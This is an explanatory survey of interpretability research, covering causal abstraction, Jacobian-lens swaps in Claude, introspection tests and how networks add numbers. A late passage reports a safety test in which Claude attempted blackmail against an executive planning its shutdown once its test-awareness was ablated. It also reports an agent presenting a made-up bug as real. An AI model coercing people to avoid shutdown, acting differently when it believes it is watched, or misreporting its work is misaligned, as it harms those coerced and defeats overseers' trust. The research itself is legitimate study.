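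The first is input-injectivity, which means that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. Every layer therefore keeps all the information about the input, even if later layers don't use it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer has this property with probability 1 if its activations are exact real numbers. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a trained equality network and found no two with the same activations.

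The second is output-surjectivity, which requires that at every layer, for every possible answer, there are some activations from which the rest of the network would produce that answer, even if no real input produces those activations. Some language models may fail this condition because they can never rank certain tokens first, but this appears to be rare in practice.

The other assumptions are mostly technical. The inputs must be countable, meaning they could be numbered, as all finite texts can. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.

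The proof builds the map to order. Here is the idea for one layer of a network that solves the equality task:

1. Number the inputs. Say that (A, A, B, C) is number 17 and (D, E, F, F) is number 23. By input-injectivity, each leaves its own vector at this layer.
2. Give each vector new coordinates that all repeat the number of its input. The vector for input 17 becomes (17, 17, 17) and the vector for input 23 becomes (23, 23, 23).
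3. Let the first coordinate stand for P and the second for Q. Each identifies the whole input, so a look-up table can supply the value. For input 17, P is True and Q is False.
4. Import P from input 23 into input 17, which gives (23, 17, 17). No input produces this combination by itself, and it records exactly which inputs the researcher combined. The algorithm's answer after this swap is True.
5. The map must now turn (23, 17, 17) back into activations. Nothing so far determines which ones, so choose activations that make the network answer True. By output-surjectivity they exist, and there are enough of them to give every combination its own.

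Repeating this layer by layer completes the map. After every swap, the network gives the algorithm's answer because step 5 wrote that answer into the map. The argument requires only that the network answer ordinary inputs correctly and be able to produce each answer, however it solves the task.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tried to find such a map in practice, because a proof that one exists doesn't guarantee that it can be found. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it, and varied the network's size to control how complex the map could be.

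On the equality task, rotations gave the same pattern as in 2023, with a good match in the first layer and a poor one in the third. The more powerful maps gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. The earlier evidence about where the network compares the objects therefore depends on allowing only rotations. The most powerful map scored over 80% on untrained networks.

They then tested four sizes of Pythia on the name task previously studied in GPT-2. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the names in a sentence occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. All four models could be matched to the algorithm, although the two smaller ones never learned the task. Before any training, all four matched it with a score of 100%. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

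An untrained model can't pick the right name, so the map must have learned much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had shown that powerful probes can do the same. Interventions were meant to improve on probes by showing what a network uses, but this intervention itself relies on a trained map.

Training still made simpler maps work better. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to master the name task at about step 3,000. A reversible network of eight layers gave nearly perfect matches throughout training, even at the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy. In the equality task, simpler maps also improved as training went on. This suggests that training arranges the relevant information in a form that is easier to read and change, which the perfect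 scores alone would not show.

In the equality task, the algorithm that uses only the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% even with the powerful map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The reversible network fitted over 99% of its training examples when there were 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. It seems to have been too small to memorise the huge look-up table that the proof requires.

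Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network encodes in some other way, but they learn nothing from a match if they allow any map. There is no agreed principle for choosing a limit between these extremes.

### Keeping the map simple

The easiest reply is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no case where a large pretrained language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. Othello-GPT seemed to represent its board non-linearly until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours".

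Some small networks are exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol's identity and whose magnitude encodes its place in the sequence. When a symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

Linear maps may also partly learn the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the name task. Restricting the map relies on an assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that assumption for the name task, because the linear scores rose along with the model's ability, but they say they can't formalize this intuition. They advise deciding case by case.

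### Testing the match on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a different reply. They accept the theorem and point out that philosophers have met the problem before. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if one may freely choose how to map physical states to a program's states, then saying that an object runs a program means almost nothing. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the object's causes and effects to mirror the program's. The new theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the map can still be chosen freely.

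They respond by separating implementation from explanation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if some map, however strange, lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But the match explains the network's behaviour only if it also helps predict what the network will do in new situations.

They illustrate the difference with a small two-part circuit for the equality task. The first part computes a = b, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Neither part computes c = d, but c = d is true exactly when their outputs agree, so a reversible recoding turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm. To "set c = d to True", a researcher has to rewire the second part to copy the first. On their definition the circuit implements the algorithm, though they grant that many people would feel it doesn't really.

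If a child solves the task with shapes and faces, the explanation "she checks whether each pair is the same" predicts that she will also solve it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation was too broad. Similarly, in work on the price task, locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly when the prices were in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

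An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. In the name task, they had used different sentences to learn the map and to test it, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they tested on entirely new names, they could no longer match the untrained Pythia model, even with complex maps. The fully trained model still matched perfectly with the non-linear map and fairly well with a rotation. The map for the untrained model had evidently relied on particular names, while the trained model contained something that carried over to new ones.

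Testing the map on new inputs seems to me the best answer to the theorem, because it rules out a look-up table without assuming what shape a representation must have. But the test's strength depends on how new the inputs are. It took new names, not just new sentences, to expose the untrained model's map.

Calling every match an implementation also makes it unclear when a network has misrepresented something. Suppose a network solves the equality task but wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. Judged against the obvious algorithm, it has misrepresented that pair. But a longer algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, and judged against that algorithm the network has made no mistake. To meet Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to be wrong, researchers therefore have to prefer a simpler algorithm to a more exact one. Geiger,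 Harding and Icard accept this. They suggest that simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better, although this needs testing in each case.

### Untrained networks as a control

The comparison with an untrained network is useful even when the maps are linear. If the same search works equally well on random weights, the match isn't evidence of anything the network learned. In the name task, both networks passed with familiar names, so this control was informative only with new names.

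Researchers demonstrated a similar error in neuroscience in 2009. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. They had tested thousands of tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests, so a few were bound to look active by chance. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues applied the example to AI interpretability, where several methods yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The salmon result came from noise, while a powerful alignment map can really control an untrained network. But in both cases, the search was so flexible that a positive result was likely whatever the researchers were studying.

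An average accuracy of 85% might mean that the algorithm fits the network perfectly on 85% of inputs and not at all on the rest, or that it fits loosely on all of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that sorts inputs by how the network responds to swaps, and finds groups on which the proposed algorithm fits almost perfectly. In a small logic task, the groups also helped to improve the algorithm. The method needs a candidate algorithm, and most of the tests involved only one intermediate variable. Researchers who choose inputs because the algorithm fits them also need to confirm the fit on new inputs.

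### Several algorithms for one network

An algorithm that passes these tests may still not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the map between a network and an algorithm is not unique, even when both are fixed.

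Sometimes this does no harm. As with Alpaca's price limits, one algorithm may simply describe the other in less detail. Genuine rivals are more troublesome. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on a task whose answer depends on three comparisons, X, Y and Z, and considered two ways of computing it:

(X and Y) or (Y and Z)
Y and (X or Z)

Both formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Only the first computes "X and Y". With rotations, the second formula matched the network better, especially in later layers. With the powerful map, both matched almost perfectly, so a researcher who tested only one of them would have seen an excellent score without learning that the other scored about as well.

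More swaps can help, as they did in the table for the equality task, but only if the map can't be adjusted to fit each rival algorithm. Comparing a few plausible algorithms with the same restricted map gives better evidence than one high score, but it can't rule out algorithms that nobody tested.

### What a swap can establish

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation underlies much of this work, sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association concern which things tend to occur together. Questions of intervention concern what would happen, typically on average, if someone changed something. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

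A probe provides evidence of association. Ablation and patching measure the effects of interventions, such as how much changing some activations alters the answers over a set of prompts. But claims about reasoning are often counterfactual. "The network answered False to this input because it found that a = b" implies that it would have answered differently if it had found that a ≠ b. An average over many prompts doesn't establish this for any one of them. Removing a head may lower overall accuracy without changing the answer to this particular input.

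The third level is especially difficult in medicine because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. But a researcher can answer a counterfactual about a network's *activations* by running the same input again with only one activation changed.

Getting from there to a counterfactual about concepts is difficult because no activation comes labelled "a = b", so the alignment map has to supply the label. With the map from Sutter and colleagues' proof, every swap on every input would give the predicted result, but the claim about what the network "found" would still be unfounded. Running more swaps with the same map on the same inputs can't fix this. The evidence has to come from outside the fit, for example from names or currencies that weren't used to choose the map.

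## Unspoken intermediate steps in Claude and other models

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person would think of a spider and then remember that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a language model also answers in two steps, it has to do the first without writing it out, during the single pass through its layers that produces "8".

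The model may not take that step. Plenty of text mentions webs, legs and the number eight together, and a model that has learned to associate them can answer correctly without representing a spider. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model took the step. A researcher would have much better evidence if they could find the representation of a spider inside the network, replace it with that of an ant, and get the answer "6".

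### Early searches for the missing step

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for unspoken steps in LLaMA-2 with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the model must first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother. For the first step, they checked whether the activations encoded him more strongly than when the prompt named someone else's song. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that encoding brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder outright. For some types of question, the model seemed to use both steps in more than 80% of prompts. But on average the evidence was strong only for the first step, and only that evidence grew with the size of the model.

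In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found a possible reason why models fail some two-step questions. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model typically identifies John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono only later. By then it may have passed the layers that store the fact it needs. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could process it again. In the best case, at least one such copy produced the right answer for more than half of the questions the model had got wrong. This figure is generous because they tried many combinations of layers, but it suggests that models often complete the first step with too few layers left for the second.

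*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) traces the chain of steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that led to one output and how strongly each influenced the next. To draw one, researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs whose activations are easier to interpret, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so the model apparently used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

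The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's account on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

Each attribution graph covers only one prompt and doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Whatever the substitute model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

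### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, now or later, in text of any kind. They then tested whether Claude also uses those directions when it doesn't say the word.

An older method, the logit lens, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it were the final one and converts it into scores for words. This works reasonably well near the end of the network but often gives gibberish earlier, because the later layers still have to transform the activation. The new method estimates how those layers will transform it.

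Let h_layer be the residual-stream vector at some layer and token position, and let h_final be the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Adding a small vector δ to h_layer changes the final vector by approximately

(∂h_final / ∂h_layer) δ.

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in h_final changes as one number in h_layer changes. On any single prompt, the slopes reflect both what the activation generally leads the model to say and how that prompt happens to use it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the slopes over positions in 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

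J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer].

Suppose increasing the activation along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.8 in each of three texts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 0.9, but only in the one about counting legs. The averages are 0.8 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the direction corresponds mainly to "spider".

To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last steps, which are a rescaling and the output matrix W:

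word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h_layer)).

The result is a ranked list of words. Each row of the matrix WJ is also a direction in the layer's activation space, with one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids a weakness of distributed alignment search, which uses an optimiser to find swaps that work. The J-lens uses averages from text unrelated to the test questions about spiders, and its labels come from the model's own vocabulary, so a successful swap isn't the result of such a search.

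The method also takes little enough compute to try on small open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses on a version of the spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the J-lens, "spiders" ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" appeared.

### A small part of each activation

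A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions can add up to any activation whatsoever. It would mean nothing to say that an activation lies among them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a *few* of these directions can produce, usually no more than 25, when added in positive amounts. Any activation then splits into the nearest such combination and a remainder:

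h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₅v₂₅ + remainder, with every a ≥ 0.

They chose 25 because, in a typical activation from the middle layers, adding further J-lens directions improves the match no more than adding random ones.

The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. This means that most of the variation from one activation to another comes from something else, such as syntax and record-keeping about individual tokens. As *J-Space* points out, it doesn't mean that the J-space part occupies 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information.

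The readouts also depend on depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they are mostly noise in the first third of the network, recognisable concepts in the middle layers, and just the next word in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such concepts or encode them in a form that the lens can't read.

### Turning a spider into an ant

Gurnee and colleagues swap two concepts by exchanging the amounts of their directions in an activation and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose the activation is h = (3.3, 0.4, 2) and the directions are v_spider = (1, 0, 0) and v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

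1. Find the amounts of the two directions in h. They are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", since 3v_spider + 0.5v_ant = (3.3, 0.4, 0). The remainder is (0, 0, 2).
2. Exchange the amounts, which gives 0.5v_spider + 3v_ant = (2.3, 2.4, 0).
3. Add the remainder back. The new activation is (2.3, 2.4, 2).

In general,

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where the columns of V are the two directions, c is the pair of amounts, here (3, 0.5), and σ exchanges them. Solving for both amounts together matters because the directions overlap. Measured against "ant" alone, this activation would seem to contain 2.3 units of ant when it contains only 0.5.

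Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, over a range of middle layers. The table gives three of their results.

| Prompt | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| Second line of a couplet, after "The soldier marched into the night" | fight for light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
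| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | big and bigger for long and longer | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |

In the spider example, the researchers inserted the concept of an ant, and the model answered with the number of legs on an ant. In the couplet, the model changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending, so it must have been using the rhyme before writing it. The Chinese example is more surprising because the swap used directions for English words, yet it changed the model's answer in Chinese.

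On 50 two-step questions, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the answer that followed from the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model could still be using a shortcut, as Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then detect something French, detect that the question asks for a capital, and add the two directions. It would never have to identify France and then look up its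 capital, but swapping France for another country would still change the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping an intermediate concept works only because it also inserts part of the answer. If so, the concept swap should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer itself. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which Nanda thinks makes this explanation unlikely in Claude.

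Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with mixed results. They used a J-lens built from just 25 samples of text. Experiments with several languages and with misspelled words gave results like Claude's. On two-step questions, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which is what the shortcut explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, but he says Qwen may be too weak for them or his team may have made a mistake. He still accepts the main claim that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, although the good evidence for this on two-step questions so far comes from Claude.

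### One country, many questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different tasks reuse the same representation by making the same swap in several questions. When they swapped the representation of France for that of China, Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, swapping the country would have changed at most one answer if the model stored a separate copy for each kind of question. That argument is reasonable, but the results were much less consistent in a larger test, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). These totals cover all four categories,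 though they are sometimes quoted for France and China alone.

A double-strength swap makes the new concept stronger than the old one was. This increases the risk, which Grant and colleagues described, that unnatural activations give the right output for the wrong reason.

Swaps worked best for countries, whose J-lens directions closely matched the original activations, and worst for number words, whose directions matched poorly. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or encodes them inside it in directions that don't line up with the words "two" and "three".

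This test is also weaker than the two-step questions at ruling out Nanda's shortcut. If the representations of Paris, French and Europe all contain some general "Frenchness", replacing it with its Chinese equivalent could change all three answers. And because the prompts name France, the test shows how Claude uses a concept it has been given, rather than one it has worked out.

### What carries on without the concept

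In another experiment, Claude read a passage of Spanish that never named the language. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped Spanish for French:

- Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered "French".
- Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
- Asked for the currency used before the euro, it said "Franc" instead of "Peseta".
- Asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish.

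It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The results were nearly the same across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts for all of these tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on it.

The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question and left the passage unchanged, so Claude could have continued in Spanish by relying directly on the passage's Spanish words. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a clear division between using a concept to answer a question and using it to write, although the results seem to suggest one.

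A second experiment deals with this better, because the swap covered every position. Claude read text with lines of roughly equal length. When continuing the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts, and replacing any line length in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the next line. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". So Claude must have encoded the length in some form each time, but the J-space mattered only when Claude had to state the length or do something new with it.

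Gurnee and colleagues then removed J-space content in bulk by deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words Claude was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The ablation changed Claude's predictions on ordinary text far less. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a review was positive, pick the odd one out and find an answer in a passage about as well as before. But it became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets.

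Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. The damaged tasks don't fit that description perfectly, because they include TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and the researchers treat recalling a single fact as automatic. Claude mostly kept the ability to choose or locate an answer and lost the ability to compose one. The J-lens finds directions that influence *future* words, so deleting them could interfere with composing an answer even when no reasoning is involved. The collapse on two-step questions is harder to explain this way, because those answers are very short.

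On school mathematics problems, the ablation hurt performance much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Presumably, Claude could read an intermediate result from its own text instead of holding it in its activations.

Removing a few concepts can also change a decision. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readouts while Claude was still reading the emails. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13. Claude may have behaved better in the original runs because it suspected a test. However, the ablation also cut the share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was being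 tested from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next, so suppressing these written statements may account for part of the change.

### Is it a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes do most of the brain's work separately, and that information becomes available for speech, planning and memory when it enters a shared channel with limited capacity. The theory is also an account of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their experiments test only what the representations do.

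In their response, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels to it in the J-space's limited capacity and in the way many tasks can draw on it. At first they thought the capacity looked too high, since 25 active directions is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. But several directions often belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

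They also proposed a test modeled on experiments with people. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but not France, then had to name either the country or, in a second version, a different country. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. In the later layers, the same ablation made "France" a less likely answer in both versions. The same word can therefore have different functions at different depths, and a swap across many layers at once will mix their effects.

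Dehaene and Naccache point out differences from the brain too. Loops between brain regions can keep a thought active, whereas information in a transformer passes through each layer once, so the model has to write a thought down to keep working with it for longer. The J-space also has no neurons of its own and uses the same ones as everything else in the model.

In a separate response in the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues ask whether the J-space is one thing. They accept that Claude has a set of representations with special uses, but those representations might reach the rest of the network by many unrelated routes, in which case there would be no single workspace. Some evidence points to shared machinery. Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads that seem to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. When they switched off the top 1%, Claude's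 success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues find this promising but inconclusive, since each head may copy only part of the J-space.

The narrower question of whether Claude uses unspoken concepts hardly depends on whether those concepts share a channel. Changing the concept "spider" to "ant" changes the number of legs Claude gives in its answer, whether or not "spider" shares a channel with the concept of France and the rhyme for "night".

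### A lens made from speech

Gurnee and colleagues chose their directions for their effect on Claude's output, so changing those directions would be expected to change the output. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about the J-space's broad influence on the network. This objection is serious for the simplest experiments but weaker for the spider experiment, because the direction for "ant" should make Claude more likely to output "ant", and Claude answered "6".

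Nanda suggests why a model might use the same direction for both speaking and reasoning. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball immediately, before any question about his sport appears. Many later computations might use that information, including the one that outputs the word "basketball". It would be efficient for all of them to read the same direction. If so, a method that finds the direction for saying the word will also find, at least approximately, the one used for reasoning.

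Gurnee and colleagues also tested the connection in the other direction, by training Haiku 4.5 on what to say and measuring how its behavior changed. They interrupted it in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They did not ask it to reflect in the tests that followed. In one test, it was an agent that had made up a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means presenting the made-up bug as real. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22, while the same ablation made no difference to the untrained version. Nanda likes the technique but doubts that it provides much evidence about the J-space in particular, since several other theories would have predicted the improvement.

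To test how much happens outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a part outside it, then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
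|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The rest of the averaged representation | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The small part accounts for most of the effect. The 28% is substantial, but nearly all of it disappears when the J-space can't change in response. This suggests that later layers normally convert information from outside the J-space into J-space form before using it. The result doesn't show that all reasoning takes this route, because Gurnee and colleagues chose questions whose intermediate answers have one-word names.

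Many concepts take more than one token to write. The J-lens has one direction per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get round this with a second lens, which they built by averaging activations at points where a given word was about to appear. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, Claude changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the directions for the first fragments of the two names didn't work. However, the second lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps in between.

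Neither lens shows how concepts are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether Claude has represented that spiders have eight legs or has merely activated three related words. The swaps help, because replacing the animal changes the answer to match the new animal's number of legs. They show that some later computation applies the relation between an animal and its legs, but not how Claude represents that relation.

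### Can a model report what is inside it?

In one of several Anthropic experiments that rely on Claude's reports about itself, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens readout just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped it for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby". Anthropic argues that if the J-space only displayed a decision made elsewhere, like a scoreboard, the swap wouldn't have changed the answer. That seems right, but the result was also close to guaranteed, because the lens's direction for "Rugby" is by definition one that tends to make Claude say "Rugby".

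In a concept injection experiment, researchers told Claude that they might plant a thought in its activations, then asked what it detected. While Claude was reading the question, they added the J-lens direction for "lightning", and it reported lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in most trials. It didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the direction was not just making it say the word as soon as it could.

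It is doubtful that this is introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) requires that the model's report depend on internal information that nobody could get from the input alone, and that it come from a representation *of* the model's own state, not just from the state itself. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large would detect many injections without representing anything about itself.

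One line of research fails even the first condition. Researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input words did as well as the models or better, so success at this task doesn't by itself show that a model knows its own activations. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

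Concept injection meets the first condition, because the change is inside the network. To examine the second, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when prompt tampering was a separate answer option, the models couldn't distinguish it from injection. Llama mostly chose injection whatever had happened, and Qwen mostly chose no interference. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

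Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude this way, because outsiders have no access to its activations. A general sense of something unusual also wouldn't explain why Claude named "lightning" in particular. But the injected direction could supply that word by itself, so naming it correctly doesn't require Claude to represent its own state either.

The best evidence in this area doesn't rely on Claude's testimony. In the spider experiment, Claude only had to give the number of legs, and nobody asked how it had reached its answer. This matters because a model can use an intermediate result and still be wrong about its own method. Dehaene and Naccache note that in earlier research, Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers bore little resemblance to what happened inside it.

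## How language models add numbers

Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 one column at a time. They add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. A network that answers "95" may use a different method. Researchers can find out which method it uses by examining its internal computations, because they know which intermediate results each method would produce.

### Addition as rotation

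*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest case, a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers return to 0 when they reach a limit, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The network trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and eventually added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

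It had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. With only 12 numbers, each would be 30 degrees from the next, and the sum of 9 and 5 would go like this:

1. The number 9 becomes an angle A of 270°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 becomes an angle B of 150°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5.
2. Two standard identities combine them. cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which is 0.5, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, which is 0.87.
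3. Those are the coordinates of the point at 60°, the position of the number 2. The network scores every possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of that answer. The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score almost the same as its neighbours. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn from the next. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, nearly as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

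Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations. The network's loss, a measure of its error, was normally 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Its MLP affected the output almost entirely through ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of five frequencies. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Removing everything else from the MLP's activations halved the loss. They also removed frequencies from the final logits. The loss rose considerably without any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when only those five were kept. This test is weaker because it edits the output itself, so it shows only what the output consists of.

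The starting vectors for the numbers also contained a sixth frequency, which later parts of the network hardly used. A probe would presumably have detected it as easily as the others.

The same kind of ablation showed when the rotation method formed during training. The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through them. It built the rotation method over the next 8,000 passes, but its error on new sums stayed as high as before, so its answers did not reveal the change. The number of frequencies a network uses depends on how it is trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained in the usual way needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3.

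### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that they don't all learn the same method. A network with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles as described above. A second network had fixed attention weights, so it couldn't use attention to multiply sines and cosines. It learned the Pizza algorithm instead.

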